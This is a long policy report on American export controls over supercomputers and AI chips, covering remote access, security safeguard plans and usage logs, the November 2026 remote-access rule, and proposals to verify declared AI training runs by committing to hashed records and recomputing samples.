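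A progress report explains what the work is for, because its author wants a superior to understand it. Program files and accounting records rarely do this. The calculations also appeared alongside experiments and equipment that made sense only as parts of a weapons programme, so the inspectors did not have to interpret a simulation on its own. They did not need to know which computer had run it, either. The same evidence would have been less useful to an export official, who has to decide about one machine and wants to know how it is being used now.

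Commerce's agents could not have copied the method. They visited as guests, saw what the holder agreed to show them and had no right to search an office or hold on to a government's secret files. The IAEA had its powers because the Security Council had imposed them on Iraq after it lost a war. Even so, Iraq did not hand over a further set of documents until 20 August 1995, more than four years after the resolution. The IAEA's *Implementation of United Nations Security Council resolutions relating to Iraq* (1996) describes inspectors still following up those documents and comparing Iraqi statements with the originals from 1991.

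## Shared machines and remote users

In the example of the meteorological institute, its own staff ran the nightly weapons simulations for a laboratory in another city. The laboratory could have run them itself remotely, because large computers of the 1990s normally served many people, some of whom connected from elsewhere over a telephone line or a data network.

### How one computer serves many people

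A processor works on one program at a time. In basic time-sharing, the operating system gives each program a turn lasting perhaps a hundredth of a second, saves its place and moves on to the next, so that each user seems to have sole use of the machine. This suits light work such as editing files, but large simulations would not all fit in memory at once, so supercomputer centres usually queue them. The user states how many processors, how much memory and how many hours a job needs, and a scheduling program starts it when enough of the machine is free. Many centres reserve the night for the largest jobs.

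Each user needs an account, which consists of a name, a password and a set of permissions. An administrator can create one in a few minutes. In a remote login, the user's own computer sends keystrokes to the large machine and displays the text that comes back. After logging in, a user in another city can use the machine in much the same way as someone in the building.

A remote user needs to transfer very little data. An input file of 100 kilobytes would have taken about 14 seconds to send over a 56-kilobit modem, the fastest ordinary kind in 1998. A hundred snapshots of a simulation with 300,000 grid boxes, 1.2 gigabytes in all, would have taken two days by modem but about 80 minutes over a leased line carrying two megabits a second. The user could also have left the snapshots on the machine and downloaded a page of summary figures.

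### Four hours a night

Suppose the institute has a 6,000 MTOPS machine, which a supplier could sell to a civilian buyer in Tier 3 without a licence under the 1996 rule. The institute lends all of it to the weapons laboratory from midnight until four. In those 14,400 seconds the machine can perform 86.4 trillion operations. A 1,000 MTOPS machine running round the clock performs the same number in a day:

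6,000 MTOPS × 4 hours = 1,000 MTOPS × 24 hours = 24,000 MTOPS-hours

The loan looks harmless by this measure, which counts total computing but not how much of the machine each job can use. Even a military customer could buy a 1,000 MTOPS computer without a licence, since the limit for such customers was 2,000 MTOPS. The loan would have to last eight hours a night to match a machine at that limit.

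| Arrangement | Operations per day | Time for a job of 24,000 MTOPS-hours | Memory available to the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole 6,000 MTOPS machine, four hours a night | 86.4 trillion | 4 hours | All of the large machine's |
| A sixth of its processors, all day | 86.4 trillion | 24 hours | About a sixth, if each processor has its own memory |
| A separate 1,000 MTOPS machine, all day | 86.4 trillion | 24 hours | Whatever the small machine has |

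Memory probably matters more than speed here, because all three arrangements finish one such job a day. With a sixth of the memory, a three-dimensional simulation has to use grid boxes about 1.8 times as wide in each direction, which may blur the detail the laboratory wants to study. If a job needs more than four hours, the program can save its state at four in the morning and resume the next night. The arrangements are equivalent only in theory. A machine with many processors loses more time to coordination than a small one, so the laboratory would get somewhat less than 24,000 MTOPS-hours of useful work.

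If an institute gives remote users a sixth of its supercomputer's time, the machine's serial number, address and number of boards stay the same, and the institute still issues its morning forecast. The remote users may run their jobs at an hour when the institute's own staff don't want the machine.

### What the visitor could learn about remote users

Commerce's guidelines told officials to determine who, if anyone, had remote access to the computer and what they used it for, but officials had few ways to check the answers. They could have asked the administrator to print the list of accounts and recent logins, which a Unix machine normally keeps. But the laboratory might be using the account of a meteorologist who had shared his password. If it connected through a university's computer, the log would show the university's address. The administrator could also edit the list before printing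 it.

The official would have learned nothing from seeing a network cable, because a weather service needs observations from outside all day. The laboratory could also have used the machine without a network, by having a courier bring the input on tape and take the results away.

For an unlicensed machine, the official also had no independent record of remote users to consult, because the exporter's report named the end user but had no entry for them. If the staff said that nobody outside used the computer, the official could do little more than write that down. An admission was more useful because it gave the government a name to look up in its own files.

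### What a licence counted as access

Licensed machines had stricter terms. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* is a model for the documents that end users had to sign. A version from after April 2006 defines computational access as "the ability to create, load, or execute a program", including any powers of system administration. The definition excludes retrieving stored data, as well as sending transactions to an approved program and receiving the replies, as a bank's branches do.

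The distinction works well for a bank. A cashier in a distant branch can change an account balance but cannot make the computer do anything other than banking, while a programmer with a login can. It works less well for simulation. If the approved program computes the flow of materials under pressure, a remote user limited to supplying input can still enter data for a warhead instead of a storm. Whether that input counts as "transactional data" is open to interpretation, but the banking example suggests that BIS did not have it in mind.

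The standard plan required the end user to get the bureau's authorisation before allowing remote computational access, and then to keep an audit trail of every user. It also barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the computer, on site or remotely, without prior American approval. Commercial buyers only had to avoid giving those nationals the ability to program the machine.

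BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which was on its website in 2004, required every license application to state whether there would be remote users, where they were and whether their access would be full or limited. If they had full access and were not tied to one software application, each remote site might need its own addendum to the safeguard plan, usually signed by someone responsible for that site. A large corporation whose branches ran only business or financial software needed one plan for all of them. BIS scrutinized universities, research institutions and military buyers more closely, especially if they had remote users with full access.

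A signature made a particular person at the remote site answerable and gave the government a name to check, but it could not show who else used that site's password. The requirement probably had most of its effect before the sale. Of the 101 licence applications that followed agency objections in 1998 and early 1999, Commerce returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. GAO found that some were returned because exporters had missed the 30-day deadline for supplying further information, typically about the end users, the remote users or whoever would install and service the machine. Other exporters withdrew for ordinary reasons, such as a cancelled order, so the 79 do not measure how often remote users were the obstacle.

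### Civilian buyers with military ties

The 1996 rules depended on exporters being able to sort buyers into civilian and military. Remote access weakens that distinction because a civilian owner can have military users. Ordinary business ties weaken it further. For example, a telephone company that carries the army's calls serves the military even if no officer has an account on its supercomputer.

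The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, one of the bodies that reviewed exporters' notices, objected to 59 proposed sales between February 1998 and March 1999. Of these, 39 were to China, including 29 to telecommunications buyers. The agency's officials told GAO that these buyers had close ties with the Chinese military, so the computers could help with military command and control. The Defense Department had similar worries about several other civilian organisations in China.

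The officials based these objections on what they knew or believed about the buyers, and GAO did not publish the evidence for the ties. The objections also covered a small part of the trade, since exporters filed 503 notices for China in that period and the agencies let 442 of the sales go ahead without a licence. American universities and telephone companies have military contracts too, so a government that refused every buyer with such ties would have few large civilian customers left. In practice the agencies distinguished ordinary ties from close ones, which an exporter could hardly do from a sales file.

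Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received HPCs without a licence. Four were in China, where the agencies feared the computers would be diverted from telecommunications and university buyers to military or weapons work. One was an Israeli university with possible links to weapons proliferation. The other four were in India, where the agencies based their objections on the sanctions that followed the 1998 nuclear tests.

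Commerce replied that the nine were only 2.61 per cent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the share was small but thought the cases showed that the notices could expose suspect buyers. Neither figure measures how many earlier buyers were suspect, because the agencies looked again only at those that ordered another computer.

### Renting an AI accelerator

A cloud company does openly, as its business, what the institute in the example did in secret. It rents out its servers in a data centre by the hour or the year. The customer opens an account, loads its own programs and data over the internet, and collects the results the same way. By the definition in the old safeguard plans, this is full computational access, which someone who only types questions into a chatbot would not have.

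Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a cloud company. The chips are in the declared building, their labels are genuine, and each one correctly signs the inspector's random number. A server in Singapore times the replies, which arrive fast enough to show that the chips are nearby. The cloud company operates the chips, as it declared. Every possession check passes while the customer trains its model on the chips from abroad. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte, which the customer can copy home in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit line.

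The practice is large, though outsiders can only estimate its size. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented power comes from Southeast Asia.

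By her own estimate, 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent. An outside analyst therefore cannot tell who the tenants are for nearly a third of the capacity. Both figures cover data centres of all kinds, so they do not measure the share of AI chips in Chinese use.

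The clearest example is ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. It is the main link to China for Bridge and DayOne, the two largest China-linked operators in the region, which together hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the ten biggest operators. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 per cent, of a ByteDance loan of about $29.5 billion, reportedly to finance data centres in Southeast Asia.

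### What American law allowed until November 2026

The renting was legal for most of this growth. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this position in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a licence. The bureau reasoned that an export happens when goods, code or controlled technology leave the country, and that a remote customer who downloads none of these receives only a service.

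In January 2026, the government did regulate remote use in one narrower setting, the sale of certain advanced chips to China itself (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must review each shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its customers rigorously to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, so checking remote users is still the buyer's responsibility, much as it was for the supercomputers.

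In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Such reports could be valuable because a cloud company has a continuous commercial record of its customers, which the 1990s inspectors lacked. But a company has little reason to report a suspicious customer it profits from.

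*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August a federal agency was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. Reuters, relying on three unnamed people, reported that Chinese companies were trying in November to reserve capacity abroad before the rules tightened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

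### The rule of November 2026

BIS changed the position with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment on it. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the party doing so knows they are destined for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users.

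If a data centre begins to serve such customers after delivery, its operator has to obtain a licence then. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule also makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

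A "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Garcia Herrero considers this low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

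Like MTOPS, TPP is a rate, so the threshold does not depend on how long the customer uses the chips. A data centre that supplies 750 H100s for 24 hours stays just below the limit, while one that supplies 6,000 H100s for three hours is at about eight times the limit, although both provide 18,000 chip-hours. The rule therefore covers the short loan of a very large machine, even when the total number of operations is modest.

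The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one but, as Morrison Foerster describes it, does not add up what a customer rents from unconnected companies. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of five such companies without taking any of them over the limit. Renting this way would provide enough chips for many separate experiments or for running finished models, but it would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly.

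Enforcement depends on who the customer is, which an inspector cannot determine from the hardware. BIS expects data centres to investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. An honest operator can learn a good deal from contracts and payments, but a shell company in a third country may look like any other tenant. A front company that only rents would have an easier task than the buyer allegedly had in the Super Micro case, because it would not need a warehouse or replicas.

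Under the rule, exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to five countries that the bureau considers risky, whoever will use them: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt as long as the exporter meets the reporting requirements, which involve monthly reports according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). For other buyers, the government can ask about tenants before the chips leave, when it can still refuse the licence.

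Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) noted in *No Red Flags* on 4 December that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, presumably because the new rule still applies to the movement of chips, and a chip installed in Texas has never left the country. Wiley likewise reads the rule as narrowing the bureau's old position on cloud services without overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to make remote access subject to export controls, was still before Congress.

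The rule seems to have changed behaviour before any inspector could have visited. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its servers to stop sending them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put related loans on hold. Operators that want to keep such tenants must now apply for licences, and BIS could make it a condition of those licences that every remote site sign for its own use, as it once did for supercomputers.

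## Security safeguard plans: usage logs, approved programs and inspection rights

BIS required remote sites to sign for their own use of a supercomputer as one part of a security safeguard plan. On paper, the full plan also gave inspectors the right to see the machine's programs, its users and the records of its past work. This would let the United States check how the machine was used, which a PSV could not do.

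### The 36 conditions

The rule that relaxed computer controls in January 1996 also listed 36 safeguards that officials could attach to a licence. After several agencies had reviewed an application, the Bureau of Export Administration told the exporter which of the 36 the buyer had to accept, so a plan might contain only some of them. The buyer signed the plan, and the export authorities of its own country certified it. The list was still in the Export Administration Regulations in about 2001, as a supplement to their *Control Policy*.

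The most demanding conditions concerned programs. The operating system had to treat every job as either development or production. Users could write and test programs in development mode, which gave them only a limited share of the machine. Production jobs could use the whole machine, but nobody could alter the programs they ran. The buyer's security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that a program fitted the approved use before it could run in production.

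Under these terms the meteorological institute could have run its forecasting model at full speed every morning. To run weapons simulations at night, it would have had to get a weapons code certified, run the code slowly in development mode, or use an already certified program with warhead data. The last route was the weak point, because a program such as DYNA3D, which can simulate both car crashes and falling bombs, might be rightly certified and still be used for forbidden work.

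The computer also had to keep a log of users, dates, times and the amount of computing each user consumed. Another log listed who had permission to use the machine, for which project and why. The operating system recorded how the program behaved during each production job, so that staff could compile a statistical profile of it. The security staff had to inspect the usage logs daily, take random samples of data and keep the logs for at least a year. A licence could also cap users' monthly processor time.

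Several conditions brought in people who did not work for the buyer. The exporter's representatives had to be present when staff created accounts, assigned passwords, sampled data or certified programs, and only they could change the operating system. An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the buyer, audited the machine every quarter. A university had to set up a group of experts from each department to review every request for computing time and report any job that exceeded its agreed limits. Such a group could have understood the programs, and so could the supervising commission that Goodman and colleagues proposed for shared machines in Russia.

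Finally, the buyer had to accept an inspection at short notice at least once a year. Inspectors could read source code, compiled programs, input and output data, and files that the security staff had sampled earlier and stored securely. These samples made it harder for the buyer to remove evidence by cleaning the disk before a visit, although the staff who took them worked for the buyer.

Some buyers, such as banks, insurers and operators of reservation systems, usually got lighter conditions. The bureau estimated that each monthly report would take half an hour and each log five minutes, which is hardly enough time to study a log.

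### The standard plan

In April 2006 the government removed the section on high-performance computers from the regulations (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). It also removed the supplement containing the 36 conditions. Exporters still had to submit a plan, but its wording now came from a sample on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website. According to BIS guidance, about 90 per cent of Tier 3 licences carried this standard version.

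| | The 36 conditions, 1996 to 2006 | Standard plan after April 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who guards the machine | The buyer's staff, with guidance from the exporter's representatives | The buyer's staff |
| Usage logs | Staff inspect them daily and keep them for at least one year | Staff inspect them "to the extent necessary" and keep them for at least two years |
| Programs | Staff and exporter certify each one before it can use the full machine | Staff inspect programs as necessary and remove any that break the terms |
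| Outside audit | Every quarter | None |
| American inspection | At short notice, at least once a year | At short notice, with no minimum number |
| Remote link for the exporter | If the government requires it | None |
| Upgrades | No explicit ban, but limits on spare parts and outside networks | None without permission from BIS |

Officials chose items from the first list but applied almost all of the second, so the two are not exactly equivalent. Still, the checking moved from outsiders to the organisation holding the machine. In the standard plan, the security staff who approve users, read the logs and remove suspicious programs work for the same organisation that might be misusing it.

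Some changes made the plan stronger. An inspector arriving 18 months after a suspicious job could still ask for that day's log. The ban on unapproved upgrades and on combining the machine with others addressed the gap that had worried GAO. The standard plan also listed forbidden uses, including any work on nuclear explosives, missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction, or plants for making chemical or biological weapons. However, most commercial buyers only had to certify that they would comply.

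### What Commerce did with the plans

In 1998 GAO asked the Commerce Department how it enforced the conditions in the safeguard plans. Officials said they may have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said the exporter was ultimately responsible for monitoring the plans.

The number of machines does not fully explain this. By March 1999 only 16 of the contested Tier 3 sales had received licences. Reviewing each machine's logs for one day a month would have taken a specialist 192 days a year, which is less than one person's working year. Older licences would have added work, and the specialist would have needed training that Commerce's agents did not have, but this would still have taken far less effort than visiting every HPC in Tier 3.

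Exporters knew the machines better than Commerce did, because their engineers installed and repaired them and sometimes worked on site. But exporters had little incentive to look for violations. The 1996 conditions required them to report any suspected violation, and under those conditions a violation could lead the government to suspend the licence, block spare parts and refuse further licences. An exporter that reported a customer therefore risked its own sales. Failing to report was also a breach, but somebody in government had to read the logs to find what an exporter had not reported.

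The plans probably did more good before a sale than after it, by ruling out customers who could not accept the terms. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes an application to export a machine to a site closed to American personnel. Officials first voted against the sale. A change in export policy then removed computers below 7,000 MTOPS from the supercomputer category, so they no longer needed a security plan, and the government could approve the sale even though no American could visit the machine.

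### Guards on site

The idea of controlling use through licence conditions long predates the 1996 list. In the mid-1970s IBM wanted to sell Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, a reservation system with two large computers, 48 disk drives and 187 terminals. A task force from several American agencies studied how the Soviet authorities might misuse the system. Its report accompanies *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (Ellsworth, 1975), which Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, sent to Morton, the secretary of commerce.

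The task force saw spare capacity as the main risk. A reservation system has to handle the busiest hour of the day, so it has far more computing power than it needs on average. The second computer was meant to take over if the first one failed, and it could do other work in the meantime. The report found that someone could secretly use this standby machine with very little chance of being detected by outside observation alone. GAO reached much the same conclusion about PSVs 23 years later.

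The engineers first considered changing the hardware to disable the computers' floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers and is needed for weapons calculations. Every such change would have been either too expensive for IBM or too easy for the Soviets to reverse. The engineers did recommend halving the number of disk drives to 24 at first, since a drive is easy to carry to another computer. They also thought that a set of licence conditions could be "reasonably effective" in deterring and detecting any large diversion of computing time to military work.

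No condition on the sale could stop the KGB, the Soviet security service, from using the system to follow travellers. The KGB already received daily lists of arriving tourists, and a faster reservation system would give it better ones. Following travellers would involve the same bookings and searches as the permitted use, so even a perfect record of every job would not distinguish the two. Ellsworth told the commerce secretary that he had serious doubts about approving the sale.

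India's weather service accepted much closer supervision. In October 1987 the Indian and U.S. governments signed one agreement on the sale of a supercomputer and another on guidelines for later sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India wanted the machine for monsoon research. Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987) records that a minister told the upper house of parliament in November that Washington would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the larger X-MP/24. The X-MP/14 had one processor and four million words of memory, about 32 megabytes. The national weather centre, NCMRWF, dedicated it on 25 March 1989.

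Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the computer remained under direct American security for about five years, until 1994. The sources describe the result of this arrangement more fully than the guards' daily routine, which was probably similar to the work that the 1996 list gave to exporters' representatives. In May 1992 the Indian press reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away. Stuart Auerbach recounted this in a March 1993 article, reprinted in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

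Cray officials cited the incident as proof that the safeguards worked. They had an interest in saying so because they were trying to sell India a second machine, but the Indian reports complained of "American highhandedness", so it is unlikely that anyone invented the refusal to please Cray. No PSV of the 1990s is known to have stopped a forbidden job before it ran. However, the engineers had asked openly, so the incident doesn't show whether the guards would have caught a weather scientist running the same calculation under his own name.

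A week has 168 hours, so keeping one supervisor on duty day and night takes at least four people, or about five with holidays and illness. At five per machine, the 390 HPCs that reached Tier 3 in the first year of mandatory visits would need nearly 2,000 people, and 16 licensed machines would need 80.

The safeguards also annoyed the customer. Cray built a second computer, worth $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American agencies argued about the safeguards for two years, and India gave up on the deal in December 1992. By then India had spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 ordinary processors and could be used for nuclear work without anyone's permission. According to Cray History, the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, and a Param cost $350,000.

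Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project thought that this vindicated American policy, because it had kept a better machine from a country able to build a weaker one. The disagreement is about how good a substitute the Param was. An engineer who had moved from its developer to Cray's new owner said that it had given inexact results on the weather centre's programs, while the head of the developer said it had met the benchmarks. Both had a commercial interest in the comparison. GAO reports that American energy officials estimated the Param's performance at only about 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, but could not get access to test one.

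Exporting countries could insist on strict terms more easily while few countries made supercomputers. The United States and Japan had coordinated their supercomputer controls since 1984, so a buyer who disliked the American conditions could not count on a Japanese seller to waive them. The arrangement did not cover the machines India built itself.

### When a log is evidence of use

Most buyers would never have had a foreign guard in the computer room, so the log was the practical way for a safeguard plan to check how the machine was used. A log is good evidence of what a machine did only if it records every job, nobody has changed the entries, and a reader can tell from each entry what the job was for.

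An inspector can test completeness with simple bookkeeping, because a computer has a fixed number of hours to spend:

available machine-hours = logged + measured idle + unexplained

A machine with 1,000 processors has 720,000 processor-hours available in a 720-hour month. If the log accounts for 650,000 of them and a meter shows that processors were idle for 60,000, then 10,000 are unexplained. That is 1.4 per cent of the total, equivalent to running the whole machine for ten hours.

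The gap may have an innocent explanation. A single breakdown could take ten hours to repair, and the operating system uses some time that it charges to nobody. The inspector could compare the gap with the maintenance record, which did not have to come from the holder under the 1996 conditions because the exporter did all the maintenance. The idle figure is also inexact. If it is uncertain by 10 per cent, the true gap lies anywhere between 4,000 and 16,000 processor-hours, and a forbidden job that took the whole machine for a few hours could go undetected. A gap that is steady for a year and then doubles would be more informative than the gap in any single month.

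Suppose the institute owns this machine and gives the weapons laboratory all 1,000 processors for four hours a night, which comes to 120,000 processor-hours over 30 days. The figures in the usage logs depend on how the institute hides those hours.

| How the holder hides the work | Logged | Idle | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the entries, while an independent meter measures idle time | 530,000 | 60,000 | 130,000 |
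| Deletes the entries and reports the hours as idle, with no independent meter | 530,000 | 180,000 | 10,000 |
| Logs the jobs as weather forecasts | 650,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs the jobs on 167 extra processors that the inspector does not know about | 650,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |

The sum reveals a discrepancy only in the first case, where 18 per cent of the machine's time is missing. The second case shows why someone other than the holder has to measure the idle time. The Intourist task force had worried about this problem with a standby machine that everyone believed to be idle. The method fails in the last case because the figure for available hours is wrong, so the inspector has to count the processors first.

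A log's authenticity depends on who can change it. The administrator of an ordinary Unix machine works for the holder and can edit any file on it, including the accounting records. The 1996 conditions addressed this by letting only the exporter's staff alter the operating system. The later standard plan required software to protect the accounting records, but the holder's staff ran that software. Sending a copy of each day's log abroad the same evening would have helped, because the holder could not have revised that copy after learning that inspectors were coming. The remote link in the 1996 list could have sent these copies, but Commerce never asked for one.

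In the third case, where the holder logs the simulations as forecasts, the log may be complete and unaltered but still misname the runs. Of the listed safeguards, statistical profiles were the best way to detect this. A weather service runs its forecasts on a timetable, soon after the observations arrive, and each run resembles the one before. A second "forecast" that starts at midnight and varies in length from night to night would be a reason to question the holder. After that, someone has to examine the program and its input files, or rerun the job to see whether it gives the recorded result. Rerunning jobs as a check is now attracting attention for AI.

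### Four technical safeguards of 1994

In 1994, engineers in the United States were developing tools to automate some of this work. They expected to begin testing them within two years.

One proposed safeguard was a version of Unix that would run only programs approved in advance. It suited weather centres, oil companies, car makers and banks, which use the same few programs for years. The operating system would have enforced the certification that the 1996 conditions left to security staff. It would have been impractical for a university, where researchers write new programs every week. Like any certificate, it also had the weakness of controlling the program but not the data. Some approved programs, such as a spreadsheet or a mathematics package, can in effect run other programs that a user types in.

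Another was a sealed recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store an audit trail on a disc that can be written only once. If a machine ran 1,000 jobs a day and each entry took 200 bytes, a single 650-megabyte disc would last almost nine years. The recorder would have made it much harder to revise the log later. But it could store only what the operating system sent it, so a holder who had changed the operating system could have fed it an innocent-looking record from the start.

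A more aggressive idea, nicknamed "meltdown" software, would have made the computer stop running unless the manufacturer updated its operating system at fixed times. This would have given the seller leverage over the buyer, though it would not have shown how anyone used the machine. A country that turned inspectors away would have lost the use of its computers within months, whereas Congress had set no penalty for refusing a PSV. But a diplomatic quarrel might have shut down a weather service during the monsoon, and a determined holder might have replaced the software with an ordinary version or set back the clock.

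The last tool, and the most promising, was a program to search large logs for the few jobs worth a closer look. Its difficulty would have been that honest jobs far outnumber forbidden ones. Suppose a machine runs 30,000 jobs a month, of which 30 are forbidden, one each night. If the program flags 90 per cent of the forbidden jobs and only 1 per cent of the honest ones, it will flag 27 forbidden jobs and about 300 honest ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. An analyst could still work with that, because the 27 real alarms might all come from the same account, night after night. However, the result depends heavily on these rates, which are invented, and nobody had measured real ones in 1994.

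Officials doubted that any of these tools would soon be widely used. Nobody had shown that they were cheap, that they would catch most illegal activity, or that a determined adversary could not get around them. The third doubt was the hardest to resolve, because the holder had the machine to himself for years and could take it apart. Experiments might have resolved the first two. But the 1996 relaxation came when the tests were due and freed most of the machines in question from safeguard plans, so the government could have required the tools of few buyers.

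### What is still in force

In August 2026 the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required anyone seeking a licence to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, to include a safeguard plan signed by the end user. The requirement also applies to upgrade parts and to transfers within a country. The regulation does not specify what the plan must contain and refers applicants to the sample on the BIS website.

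The next two paragraphs of the same supplement cover AI chips and require much less information about use. The applicant must submit a purchase order, and BIS will generally license no more chips than the order lists. The applicant must also calculate the shipment's total processing performance. These figures help officials see how much computing power is leaving and for whom. Neither paragraph requires logs, approved programs or a right to inspect them.

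An AI server might also count as an HPC and so need a safeguard plan, depending on its speed in 64-bit arithmetic and its destination. AI work mostly uses shorter numbers. The 1996 list of Tier 3 countries did not include Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, where Chinese companies now rent much of their computing power. A data centre there would have been outside the requirement however fast its computers were.

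The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has attached conditions to data centres abroad by other means. In October 2024 it opened its validated end-user programme to them, which lets approved operators receive controlled chips through a simpler process if they accept security conditions. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which BIS published in January 2025, went further. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, and officials were to judge each application partly by the security requirements the recipient had agreed to. Its stated aims were to protect chips and the most advanced models from theft, diversion and misuse.

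That framework never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still contained instructions for applicants on calculating performance for countries with their own allocation of computing power, which was a feature of the framework.

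After dropping the framework, BIS issued two further controls, one in January 2026 on chips for China and one in November 2026 on remote access. Both require buyers or operators to find out who their customers are. They require more checks on who owns a remote user than the plan a Russian or Indian institute might have signed in 1996, but hardly any on what that user runs. An operator could comply without looking at a customer's programs, and many cloud companies promise their customers not to look.

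## Checking AI workloads from records and by recomputing them

The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes data-centre operators responsible for knowing their customers, but a government may also want to restrict how the chips are used. It might forbid training an AI model above a certain size without permission, running a powerful model for a barred customer, or using exported chips for military work.

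A possession check helps enforce a limit on size, because the number of chips limits how much anyone can compute. Suppose a rule covers training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years at full speed to reach the limit, so an inspector who has counted its chips has little left to check. A company with 50,000 could reach the limit in 23 days, and a count would not show whether it had. The rules on customers and military work are harder to check, since a barred user may need only a few dozen chips and the count is the same whoever uses them.

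*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared work from checks for undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the operator produced its models and outputs as it claims, and that these comply with the rule. They must also make sure that the known data centres did no undeclared work and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Most rules need much the same evidence, because inspectors who know which model, data and code an operator used can run whatever tests the rule requires.

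### Commit, sample, recompute

The main proposal for checking declared work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every large training run, with its data, code, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick a sample of chips, check that nobody had altered their built-in software, read out the fingerprints and ask the developer for transcripts of the training runs that produced them. A trusted cluster would then recompute parts of those runs. Recomputation means rerunning all or part of a declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result.

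The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. An operator who hands over a hash today has therefore committed itself to the file without revealing what is in it. Most later versions of the proposal follow the same order:

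1. The operator keeps a record of each job, including the weights, code, inputs and results.
2. It gives the inspectors a hash of each record before it knows which ones they will check.
3. The inspectors draw some of the records at random.
4. The operator gives those records to a trusted computer, which confirms that they match the hashes.
5. The computer runs the recorded jobs again and compares the results.

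The order stops the operator from altering its records for the inspection. In the 1990s a Unix administrator could edit the accounting files before the visitors arrived, and a host government could offer the sites it preferred.

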